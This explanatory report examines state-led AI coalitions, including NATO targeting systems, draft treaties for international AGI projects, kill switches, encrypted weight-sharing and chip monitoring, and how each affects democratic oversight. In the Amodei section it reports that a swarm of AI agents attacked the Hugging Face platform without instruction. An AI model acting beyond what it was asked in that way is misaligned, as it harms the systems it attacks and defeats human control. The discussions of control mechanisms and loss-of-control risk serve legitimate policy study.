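# State-led AI coalitions: shared models, intelligence and military systems, and what they do to democratic oversight

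## What a state-led AI coalition is, and how to judge its oversight

A state-led AI coalition is a group of states that jointly decides, by treaty or looser agreement, how its members build, share or use advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Today private companies and separate national agencies make most of these decisions. Consolidation means moving them to one coordinated state authority. The decisions mainly concern frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time, and the military and intelligence systems that governments build around them.

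No public record shows a group of states doing this in full, but parts of it exist, and several arrived close together in late 2026. On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom. The signatories, all partners in the US-led supply-chain initiative Pax Silica, promised to jointly protect the technology and infrastructure behind AI. “No nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone,” the State Department wrote in a release quoted in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). SI stands for Super Intelligence, the US administration's official term for AI since September. According to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), the signatories will also set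 up working groups, and US officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later.

Leaders of NATO, the 32-member military alliance, have also agreed to set up a transatlantic cloud for warfighting and to use advanced AI models, according to Dylan Browne, who runs the alliance's communications and information agency. Soha's *NATO cảnh báo phải sẵn sàng cho xung đột* reports that he told a conference this on 17 November.

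The reasons for forming a coalition differ and partly conflict. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state behind the declaration, argued in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026) that countries that each rebuild the whole chain of AI technology at home will stay a generation behind. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, calls for nearly the opposite in Europe, where it wants allies to be able to use military AI without the United States. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists aligning with a superpower and sharing sovereignty with other countries as two separate options. A coalition could serve either purpose. In both cases, one can ask whether pooling AI makes it easier or harder for parliaments, courts and the public to see what governments are doing and stop it.

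### What states can pool

The most tangible asset is compute, the chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI models. Sharing it can mean selling chips to an ally, renting the ally time in a data centre, or building one together. A data centre may be in one country and its owner in another. In September 2026 Amazon Web Services became the first cloud provider approved to handle sensitive data for all NATO members, as Tucker reported in *NATO’s thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America* (2026). The company is American, and the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities order American providers to hand over data they store abroad. Some foreign governments object, and Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus* describes a cable of 23 November in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to counter the objections. An ally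 that moves its files into a shared cloud may therefore expose them to orders from a foreign court as well as its own.

A model's owner can share it with an ally in two ways. The owner can let the ally send questions and receive answers while the model stays on the owner's machines, or it can hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without asking anyone. Access is much easier to withdraw than a copy of the weights, which the owner cannot take back, so sharing only access is safer for the owner and riskier for the ally. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* raises the prospect of a "soft kill switch", in which the supplier's home state could arrange for slower answers, slightly worse answers or a return to an older version, and the supplier could deny it. This is a scenario, not a documented case,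 but any provider of a model controls its speed and version. NATO began working with OpenAI in November under the company's Daybreak programme. UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China* describes the use of OpenAI's models to find software flaws and respond to attacks faster, and mentions no transfer of weights.

Compute and models can fall under export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or nationals. Chander notes in *The National Security Internet* (2026) that AI systems now need export licences. According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025), US regulations prevent technology sharing even with close allies. A licence can carry conditions that the receiving state's parliament may never see.

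Allies have shared intelligence for longer than any other asset, most closely in the Five Eyes partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The material they share ranges from finished reports to raw intercepts. AI encourages allies to share more raw material, because a model that looks for patterns needs large amounts of data, such as radar tracks, messages and drone video. Two rules limit this sharing. The first is releasability, a marking that shows which allied governments may see a document, dataset or system. A US paper marked “REL TO USA, GBR”, for example, may go to British officials but to no other foreign government. The second is originator control, also called the third-party rule, under which a service that receives material may not pass it on without the consent of the service that supplied it.

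Rules of this kind slow an AI system down, and military officials want them loosened. Admiral Pierre Vandier, NATO's commander for transformation, said on 25 November that the alliance has the technology but cannot share classified data on a large scale, according to Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*. He suggested that AI could mask the sensitive parts and pass on only what an operation needs. Software would then make many of the small decisions about releasing data that officials make now, and somebody would have to check those decisions.

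Command systems are the software with which commanders see the battlefield, choose targets and send orders. NATO already has one that uses AI, the Maven Smart System. When countries share such a system, a radar in one can direct a gun in another. Major General Christopher Norrie, acting commander of the US Army in Europe and Africa, described the goal as "every sensor and shooter from every nation sharing data" in London Business News' *'Every sensor and shooter' as NATO's eastern flank prepares 'one kill web'*. This requires interoperability, which Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, explains as forces operating together because they can understand each other. She warned that allies whose AI rests on different legal and doctrinal assumptions may field systems that their partners cannot use. Five years on, ICDS finds that these assumptions are diverging, with US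 policy increasingly putting speed first and rejecting regulatory constraints, while Europeans concentrate on safe, transparent and accountable use.

### Three degrees of consolidation

States can pool any of these assets loosely or tightly. In the loosest arrangements, they only coordinate national policies. Each state keeps its own chips, models and data and agrees with the others on how to regulate or protect them, as the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration did.

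States can go one step further and pool assets while each keeps control of its own share. The network NATO is building along its eastern flank, for example, has a common data layer, and every country keeps ownership and control of the information it provides, according to UA.News' *NATO develops eastern flank target-engagement data network*.

In the most tightly integrated coalitions, one joint authority holds the assets and decides how to use them. No one is publicly known to have built such an arrangement for advanced AI. The closest precedent is NATO's fleet of AWACS radar aircraft, which a group of member states owns jointly and multinational crews fly under NATO command.

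Real arrangements will not always fit this scale neatly. A speaker quoted by SIGNAL Media, the magazine of a defence electronics association, described how one nation's expertise can grow until all the others join it. Formally, such an arrangement can look like the middle degree, with every state in charge of its own data. But if ten states depend on one member's model, running in that member's data centres, that member has much of the power of a joint authority without a treaty that sets out its duties.

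The tight end is also hard to reach. Stanley-Lockman observed that plans for joint test facilities soon run into political coordination and budget problems, and that paying to use each other's sites is quicker. The more ambitious proposals also leave room for separate national choices. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, calls for a joint British-Canadian fund for military AI, shared procurement and shared testing, but says full interoperability may not be feasible in every military field. The middle degree looks the most likely for the next few years, so the example below assumes it.

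### Who may know, who may question, who may stop

Transparency is how much people outside the executive (ministers, their departments, the armed forces and the intelligence services) can find out about an arrangement and its use. Democratic oversight is the power of parliaments, courts and independent bodies to learn of, question and stop what the executive does. Either can exist without the other. A government can issue a press release about an arrangement without giving anyone power over it, and a committee that meets in private can summon a general and cut his budget without the public hearing about it.

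Three questions make these definitions easier to apply: who may know about an arrangement, who may question it, and who may stop it? The first is about access to facts, including the fact that the arrangement exists. The second is about who can demand an answer, not just ask for one. NATO (2026) reports that in July 2026 its deputy secretary general, Radmila Shekerinska, briefed the European Parliament's defence committee on the alliance's summit and answered members' questions. She came as a guest. The Parliament cannot summon NATO officials and has no vote on NATO's budget. The third question is about the means to end a practice, such as withholding money, a binding vote or a court order.

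### An invented case

Suppose three allies share a targeting system. Ardal runs listening stations near a hostile border. Belmark has drones and rocket artillery. A Corvian company built the AI model, which runs in a Corvian data centre. One night the system matches radio signals from Ardal with video from a Belmark drone and flags a truck as a probable launcher of attack drones. A Belmark officer has two minutes to decide and approves a strike. The next day reporters find that the truck belonged to a road repair crew.

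The strike is fictional, but its parts are close to real. Rozouvan reported in *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test* that NATO planned to test passing targeting data between at least two member states by the end of 2026. According to UA.News, Norrie has said that AI could help generate thousands of options for engaging targets.

Now a member of Belmark's parliament asks the defence minister what happened. The minister can confirm that a Belmark battery fired and that a Belmark officer approved it. But under originator control, the minister needs Ardal's consent to reveal the content or source of the radio signals, and may have to keep silent about any other state's involvement. The model's error rate is also hard to obtain, because the Corvian company holds the test results, and the company's contract or export licence may bar Belmark's ministry from showing them to outsiders.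 A closed intelligence committee might learn more, but governments differ on whether their own oversight committee counts as a third party under the third-party rule. If it does, the committee also needs Ardal's permission.

So the member of parliament could well learn who pressed the button but never why the truck was on the list. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, gave the standard assurance about military AI on 23 November, when he stressed that humans must keep control of decisions made with its help, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența artificială schimbă regulile războiului*. A human did decide in the invented case, but whether she had any grounds to refuse depends on what the system showed her, and Ardal keeps part of that secret.

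A parliament can summon only people within its own country's jurisdiction. Belmark's parliament can summon its own minister and officers, but nobody from Ardal's listening station or the Corvian company. Ardal's parliament could summon the head of the listening station, but its members have no reason to, because as far as they know Ardal did not fire at anything. Corvia's parliament could ask about the export licence. Together, the three parliaments might be able to work out what happened, but they have no joint committee and no right to show each other secret papers.

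The governments have ways to stop the system. Ardal can cut off its data, Belmark can order its officers to ignore the list, and Corvia can withdraw the model. But these powers don't give parliaments control over their governments. Belmark's parliament can refuse money for the system or vote to leave it, but only if it knows enough about the system to see a reason to. A court could order a halt if the dead workers' families can bring a case and the judges can see the evidence. Either decision would come months after the strike and could only affect later strikes.

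A joint authority could keep one complete log of the night's events and run one office that has to answer for them. But no parliament would have the right to summon that office unless the treaty granted it. Even without a joint authority, involving three states may help oversight, because each has its own parliament, courts and press. An Ardal court might order the disclosure of something that Belmark's minister would have kept secret permanently. Ardal could also have refused to supply its data unless every mistaken strike was followed by an inquiry. Reasoning alone can't settle whether involving several states strengthens oversight more than it weakens it.

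### Reasoning from older alliances

There is little evidence about AI coalitions themselves, and most of it comes from announcements, proposals and press reports from 2025 and 2026, often based on what officials chose to say at conferences. The eastern-flank network is not due to begin its first counter-drone operations until 2027 (Adamowski, *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*, 2026), so parliaments have no record of its operations to examine. Much of the argument therefore has to rest on older alliances, which are documented in far more inquiries, leaks and court judgments.

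The comparison is strongest on who may know what, because the old secrecy rules still apply, but even these rules are harder to apply to a shared model. An intelligence report has an author and a marking, whereas if a model is trained on data from ten services, nobody may be able to pick out one service's contribution to an answer. It is then unclear whose consent originator control would require.

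The comparison with earlier alliances is weaker on the question of who may call a halt. Alliances built their habits of consultation for slower decisions, and *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued that AI would strain allies' complex joint decision-making by speeding up combat. Companies also have a different role, because a provider can replace an AI model overnight, which an arms maker cannot do with a howitzer it has delivered. A parliament that approved the first model may not hear about the second. The members differ too. The best-documented cases of allied secrecy come from countries where an elected parliament can bring down a minister, but Qatar and the UAE, which both signed the San Francisco Declaration, have no such parliament.

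## Published designs for a coalition

The most detailed plans for a tightly integrated coalition come from researchers, and none is government policy. They are still useful because anyone who drafts a treaty has to settle questions that a joint declaration can leave vague, such as who votes, where the computers are located and who can switch them off. Most of the plans deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

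*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) set out an early plan, in which a consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The paper did not address whether such a moratorium was politically feasible. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on the same idea, said the consortium would work in closed-off facilities on an isolated network, with security clearances, and would also give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI systems. These security measures conflict with the promised oversight, since people without a clearance would find it hard to oversee the work. Later designs are more specific about members and votes, but they have the same problem.

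### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete design is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a January research note with a plain-English draft treaty in its appendix. Forethought, a research organisation, calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought's overview of this and related notes, describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the US runs the project from day to day. Forethought prefers a coalition partly because it thinks a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to become authoritarian.

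The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share secrets, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Forethought leaves Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, out of the founding group to improve the chances that China joins, but Taiwan could join later. Other governments, and companies worth more than $1 trillion, could buy shares and become non-founding members.

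All member states would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of calculations used to train a model. Anyone who wants to exceed it would need the project's approval and checks that the new model could not automate much of AI research. Countries that stay outside but keep to the limit would be "in good standing". They would get cheap, restricted access to the models, a small shareholding and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. All other countries would lose AI-related trade.

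The project would hire one or more companies, for example Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models, and would own the results. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Votes would be proportional to shares, and the US would hold 52%, so it could win any simple-majority vote. Forethought accepts this because it thinks the most likely alternative is a project that the US dominates anyway. Major decisions, such as the basic goals that developers give a model, its deployment and any release of its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

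The US would have to want such a project. Forethought suggests that a few democracies form a bloc and then bargain with the US, offering money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. The bloc could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to supply China instead. Forethought admits many of these demands look unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they knew AGI was close.

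### Split sites, kill switches and divided weights

One danger in this plan is that the US could host the project until it succeeds and then shut its partners out. Forethought proposes three safeguards.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the US and half in other founding countries. If the US government seized every data centre on its soil, that would disrupt a training run, but half of the chips in such a large project could still run many copies of a finished model. Splitting the sites therefore gives little protection once the model exists, unless the partners can also stop the American chips from running.

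The kill switches are meant to protect against a host country taking over a data centre. Each data centre would have one, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to it. If federal agents locked the foreign staff out of a data centre in Virginia, the Dutch prime minister could, in theory, send a command that stops the chips. For this to work, the command would have to reach the chips and the chips would have to respond to it, even though the US would control the building, the power supply and the network cable, and would have had years to prepare.

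Current chips probably can't do this. The best evidence comes from a very different proposal, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They think that chip owners could probably bypass remote monitoring today, and they want inspectors on site until the technology improves. They cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that good controls would take two to five years to develop, and they had seen no significant progress since. That estimate assumes a government that cheats in secret and fears the consequences of getting caught. The kill switch would have to be stronger, because a government that openly seizes a data centre has already accepted those consequences.

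Reversing the mechanism might help, so that chips shut down unless several countries keep approving their operation. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that work this way. The US could not defeat such a lock by cutting the cable, because the chips would stop when the approvals stopped arriving, but it could still try to tamper with the chips.

Forethought's main text doesn't specify how many leaders must agree to use the switch. If one is enough, any of the nine governments can halt the whole project, perhaps during an unrelated trade dispute. If all nine must agree, the US can veto a shutdown aimed at itself.

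The weights need a separate safeguard, because a kill switch cannot stop a copy that runs elsewhere. Forethought proposes to encrypt the weights so that they can't be read without a key, and to give each founder one part of that key. Two thirds of the founders, or six out of nine, would have to agree to decrypt the weights. The US would therefore need five other founders to agree, and any four founders could block decryption.

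Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a key so that any six of nine holders can rebuild it while any five learn nothing about it. This protects a model in storage. In practice, though, a chip needs readable weights in its memory both when it answers a question and throughout training, when the weights change constantly. Once six founders unlock the model for use, the people who run the data centre may be able to copy it, unless the chips can hide the decrypted weights even from their owner. Hiding them requires the same kind of tamper-proof hardware as the kill switch. Forethought recommends dividing the weights only "if technically feasible".

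The draft treaty divides the sites but includes neither the kill switches nor the divided weights, so the partners would have to rely mostly on their votes.

### When 52% becomes two thirds

The US holds 52% of the shares, the other eight founders hold 15% together, countries in good standing hold 10%, and later buyers can purchase the remaining 23%. If governments bought all of that 23% and every share carried a vote, the US would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds of the vote, which is nearly as much as the other founders hold together.

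Companies can buy shares too, but their shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were left out of the count, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes, enough to reach two thirds alone.

Two thirds of 77 is 51.3, so the US exceeds that threshold by less than one point. Other governments could bring it back below two thirds by buying just over one of the 23 points.

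The calculation also assumes that countries in good standing vote with their 10%. They may not, since they are not members and the board of governors has seats only for countries with more than 1% of the investment. Without their votes, the US would have 52/67, or 77.6%. Companies would then need to buy only 12 of the 23 points for the US to reach two thirds.

The project would sell the 23% in stages. If unsold shares don't count either, the US would have at least 67.5% before the first sale, when the project would choose its first contractor and set limits on the model's goals.

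All of this depends on whether shares without votes still count towards the total, which the main text does not specify. If they do, the US stays at 52% throughout.

In Forethought's summary of the plan, the founders' agreement is a second barrier. The US would need the support of six of the nine founders, including itself. Only five founders are Five Eyes countries, so the US would have to win over at least one of the chip countries. Any four founders could block the US.

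The draft treaty omits this rule. Major decisions need two thirds of the vote share, with no minimum number of founders in favor. With 67.5%, the US alone could choose the contractor, deploy a model, release its weights or declare that a country is no longer in good standing. Amendments also count as major decisions, so the US could drop the requirement to keep half of the compute abroad.

The omission may be a slip in a rough draft, but it determines how much the plan checks US power. Under the summary, the US runs the project but its allies can block it on a few important matters, whereas the treaty text may leave them with shares and no veto.

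### How far the Intelsat analogy goes

The plan takes its name from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments founded it in 1964 under interim agreements, which gave the US a majority of the votes through Comsat, a private company that Congress had created. The US lost this majority when definitive agreements came into force in 1973.

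Forethought copies this sequence. Its treaty would also be interim, with definitive terms due within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. The overview presents Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, benefiting both the US and its allies.

The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on what happens after the interim period. The US needed other countries in Intelsat because international phone calls had to connect to networks abroad. The owner of an AGI may not need foreign partners. If the US controlled the project for up to five years after AGI arrived, it might have little reason to give up its majority. Forethought itself considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become "a de facto world government", which was never a risk with telephone satellites. An AGI could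 also be copied onto a hard drive, unlike a satellite.

Forethought prefers Intelsat to the Manhattan Project as a model because it expects AGI's uses to be mainly commercial. But NATO already uses AI in its command systems, and the draft treaty has no specific rule on military use by members, only general promises not to violate other countries' sovereignty.

### A US programme with allied partners

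Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would give allies even less formal power. His manuscript, posted online in July 2025, describes four possible institutions. The last is a US-led partnership between allied governments and AI companies. Likely members include the UK, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia.

Belfield considers three voting systems for a coalition, which are unanimity, one vote per country, and votes weighted by funding, as in the World Bank. He concludes that each risks either gridlock or the US being outvoted. He thinks the US government would more likely notify or consult its partners and then decide. Partners could object, and could leave if they didn't like the answer. He compares this with the Joint Strike Fighter, the US-led combat aircraft programme, in which partners have limited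 access and the US gains the greatest defence benefit.

The data centres would be in the US, protected by US security agencies. Belfield also looked at spreading the work across several countries. He expects this would weaken security, and he points to an experiment in which a small, 1.3-billion-parameter model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train on a distributed network. Forethought's divided sites would have the same drawback if the project used all of them for one training run.

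The partnership would start with a pilot in which governments commit to buying the next generation of AI chips before it exists, build one computing cluster and train one model. They would then decide every one to two years whether to pay for a bigger round. If the project went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips to it first, and perhaps only to it. No law would ban private developers from training frontier models, but they would struggle to get the hardware. Belfield estimates that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one, and he acknowledges that it would concentrate power.

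The partnership could run the finished model centrally and answer allies' requests, or it could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which could adapt the model to their needs. Belfield compares sending the weights to shipping uranium from a central enrichment plant to power stations under international inspection. The US could not simply switch off the licensed copies. They would need monitoring, because a licence holder could pass on the weights or train the model to do something dangerous.

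The allies' power in this design comes from their ability to leave, and it is greatest before the project begins. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies control parts of the chip supply chain that the US needs. Once the cluster is running in the US, an ally that leaves would lose its investment and keep, at best, the last model it received. Belfield also doubts that the East Asian allies could resist US pressure, because they rely on the US for their defence against China.

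He ranks his partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. The partnership comes first on five, including legitimacy and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he says the debate is far from settled.

### A partnership without Washington or Beijing

The US would be the strongest member of either project, but *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes leaving it out. The memo, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has 29 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It is written for "AI bridge powers", countries with significant AI talent and infrastructure that cannot keep up with the frontier alone.

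They argue that without a coalition, these countries would have to rely on American or Chinese models, whose suppliers can copy their data, withhold the best models or cut them off. The alternative is to avoid foreign models and risk falling behind economically and militarily. Sharing a project makes sense because training a model costs the same however many people use it. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They warn that the method behind these figures has serious limitations. They also cite a much higher forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, of $5–10 billion for a training run by 2026.

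The partnership would start with far less computing power than the US. By the count of Abecassis and colleagues, in October 2025 the US had AI computing power equal to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. They hope the partnership can make up the difference with better methods and careful use of limited resources, citing DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the leading companies' performance while spending less. They also expect leading researchers to return, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. But the partnership would initially depend on chips from American companies, and they assume it could keep buying them.

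In the memo's blueprint, a few core facilities would bring researchers together, and other data centres across the member states could contribute computing power. The memo covers governance in much less detail than economics. It has no list of members and no voting rule, and the founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. It calls for "member state oversight" and for appointed managers to be free to act quickly, but it doesn't explain what happens when the managers and a member state disagree.

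They are more open than Forethought about military use. They promise members stronger military capabilities, among other benefits, and argue that defence planners should not depend on a model whose supplier can revoke permission to use it. A joint project would remove that risk for the armed forces. Parliaments' power to restrict military use of the model would then depend on rules the founders have yet to write.

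### A coalition to stop development

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty under which governments would pool authority over AI to prevent artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's plan. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and their code could use only methods from an approved list.

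Training needs many chips, so the coalition would have to know where they are. Within 120 days, every country would move clusters larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities and open them to inspection. Companies could keep owning their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspection might involve cameras, power measurements and remote switches that let the coalition disable chips. Sensitive facilities, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies, are the hardest for parliaments and courts to scrutinise, and they might also get fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated checks.

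An Executive Council, at first just the US and China, would govern the treaty. Both would have to agree to every active decision, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that runs inspections. That body would have to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both governments. Other countries could join the treaty and sometimes take part in debates, but the Council could admit or exclude members.

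This would give the other countries' parliaments little control. A parliament might approve the treaty once, but the US and China could then amend it between themselves, and the changes would apply to everyone. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to destroy its large chip clusters or hand them over. It could also still be attacked after leaving. If states find credible evidence that any country, member or not, is developing superintelligence, the draft lets them use cyberattacks or military force against the project as a last resort.

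Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of these powers, but think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would be more dangerous. They also acknowledge that there is currently no political will for such a treaty.

### The four designs side by side

| | Forethought | Belfield | Abecassis and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Five Eyes, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany; others can buy shares | The US and democratic allies | "AI bridge powers", without the US and China; no list | The US and China first, then as many states as possible |
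| Votes | By shareholding, with 52% for the US; two thirds for major decisions | The US decides; allies can object or leave | Left to the founders | The US and China must agree; each has a veto |
| Who builds | Companies under contract | Governments and companies in partnership | The partnership | Nobody above the training limit, apart from approved exceptions |
| Where the compute sits | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | In the US | A few core facilities, plus data centres across member states | Declared and monitored sites in each country |
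| Who holds the weights | The founders, in encrypted parts, if feasible | The partnership, and possibly licensed bodies in allied countries | Left to the founders | Each model's owner; inspectors can examine new models |
| Military use | No specific rule; general promises to respect sovereignty | Greatest defence benefit for the US | Stronger military capabilities are a stated benefit | Force against superintelligence projects as a last resort |
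| Duties to parliaments or the public | None | Calls for oversight by Congress and the courts | None; "democratic legitimacy" is an aim | Public statement on any use of force; limited disclosure |

### What parliaments, courts and the public would get

Forethought's plan and draft treaty give no role to legislatures, courts or outside auditors, and don't require the project to publish anything. Parliaments would probably have some say at the start, because most democracies would need national laws to ban large training runs outside the project, and the funding would need approval. After that, a British member of parliament could ask a minister why the project had deployed a certain model. But if Britain and the seven other smaller founders split their 15% evenly, Britain would hold less than 2% of the shares, and the treaty doesn't entitle its government to share the project's reasons with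 parliament.

Belfield is the only one of the four to call explicitly for legislative and judicial oversight. He wants strong scrutiny by Congress and the courts to prevent misuse of the project, and protection for whistleblowers to counter the effects of secrecy. He also expects a joint project to be more open than a national one, because a project that needed large sums from several countries would be harder to hide. He notes that the US government hid part of the Manhattan Project's funding from Congress and even from the vice president. For a joint project, he predicts extensive public debate in each country. The oversight institutions he names are American. Allied parliaments could refuse to fund the project, but he gives them no right to get information from it or to question the officials who run it.

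Abecassis and colleagues list democratic legitimacy among the partnership's possible goals and expect it to attract researchers who dislike secretive companies. But they don't name a parliament, court or auditor that would provide it. They propose oversight by member states, which would mean oversight by governments unless the founders decide otherwise.

Scher and colleagues' draft has the most detailed rules. Each country would have to pass or change laws as needed to punish banned research, so its legislature would have little choice about the result. A state that uses force would have to explain publicly what it attacked, why, and when it would stop, though it could delay the explanation for security reasons. The head of the technical body could publish detailed information about models only if he or she thought it might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. American and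 Chinese auditors would check on researchers and companies, but nobody outside the coalition would audit the Council.

The draft treaty would give strong protection, including asylum, to whistleblowers who tell the coalition or a member state about treaty violations or other extinction risks. Employers could not use secrecy agreements against them. The draft doesn't mention people who go to the press or who report that the coalition itself is abusing its powers.

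Disputes between countries would go to the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues borrowed parts of this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention encourages states to take suitable cases to the International Court of Justice, but their draft doesn't provide for a court. In their commentary, they suggest borrowing from the third-party rule of intelligence alliances to protect secrets. They note that the rule could keep information even from oversight bodies, and their draft contains no exception for those bodies.

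## Theory: would pooling slow an AI race?

The main strategic argument for a coalition of democracies is that if they pool their AI and get far enough ahead of China, they will have time to be careful. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known version of this argument in October 2024 and has since changed an important part of it. He has a commercial interest in such a coalition, because Anthropic makes a point of providing AI to the defence and intelligence agencies of the US and its democratic allies.

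### The entente and its revisions

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" in which democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by securing their supply chain, "scaling quickly" and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. The lead would give them military superiority, and they would share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by taking the same offer than by competing. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991". Max Tegmark (2024) quotes the passage in *The Hopium Wars*.

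Pooling would slow an AI race only if the coalition could get ahead and stay ahead, and if its lead gave it time to make AI safe or to bargain from strength.

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* still supported the coalition but put more weight on using its lead for safety. He wrote that China is several years behind the US in making frontier chips in quantity, and that withholding chips could slow autocracies for a few years. Democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully and still win comfortably. He also thought the leader might keep pulling further ahead, because each generation of AI can help design the next. But he called stopping, or even substantially slowing, the technology "fundamentally untenable", since authoritarian states would carry on and nobody could make them stop.

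Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, could now greatly reduce the danger. He wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and governments to seek whatever agreement they can with authoritarian states.

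The entente of 2024 was supposed to scale quickly, but its members would now agree to go slower. The slowdown would still be limited because Amodei wants the US to keep its lead, as Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down*. For example, a coalition 18 months ahead of China can't spend two years on safety work and stay ahead.

Amodei's most detailed plan for the coalition is in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Members would share chips freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend each other with AI, build classified computing capacity and share intelligence that AI helps to collect. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. That makes the coalition easier to join, but it means no joint body could make a member use its share of the lead to work on safety. Amodei relies on compatible national standards instead.

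It's also unclear what counts as a lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model doesn't obviously give a country military dominance if its rival has more factories, energy and engineers. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. This analogy may be right, but he offers no estimate to support it.

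### A race with no winner

Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety group at MIT, argues that neither side can win a race to AGI. If the West pursues the entente, he says, China will almost certainly pursue the same strategy, and both will cut corners. He expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, so both sides would lose massively whichever country built it first. He therefore calls it a "suicide race", unlike an ordinary arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser.

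As evidence, he wrote that most alignment research in 2024 trained models not to say bad things, which is different from making them not want bad things. He expected the first AGI to be a language model combined with memory, databases and other tools, and he challenged readers to publish an actual plan for controlling such a system.

Tegmark's alternative is to develop "tool AI" as fast as possible, meaning AI that people can control and use for specific purposes. Governments would block AGI until its developers could give a numerical safety guarantee, as jet engine makers do. He expects the US and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest and then to jointly pressure other countries. That would also be a coalition, but between the two main rivals, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

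The best answer to Tegmark is that the danger may depend on who wins and by how much. If a developer with a two-year lead is much more likely to keep control of its AI than one with a two-week lead, a lead is worth having. In his January essay, Amodei treats misalignment as a real risk but denies that first principles show it to be inevitable, or even probable. One reader who replied to Tegmark saw the central question as how loss of control compares with permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who thinks permanent authoritarian rule is much more likely will accept a greater risk of losing control.

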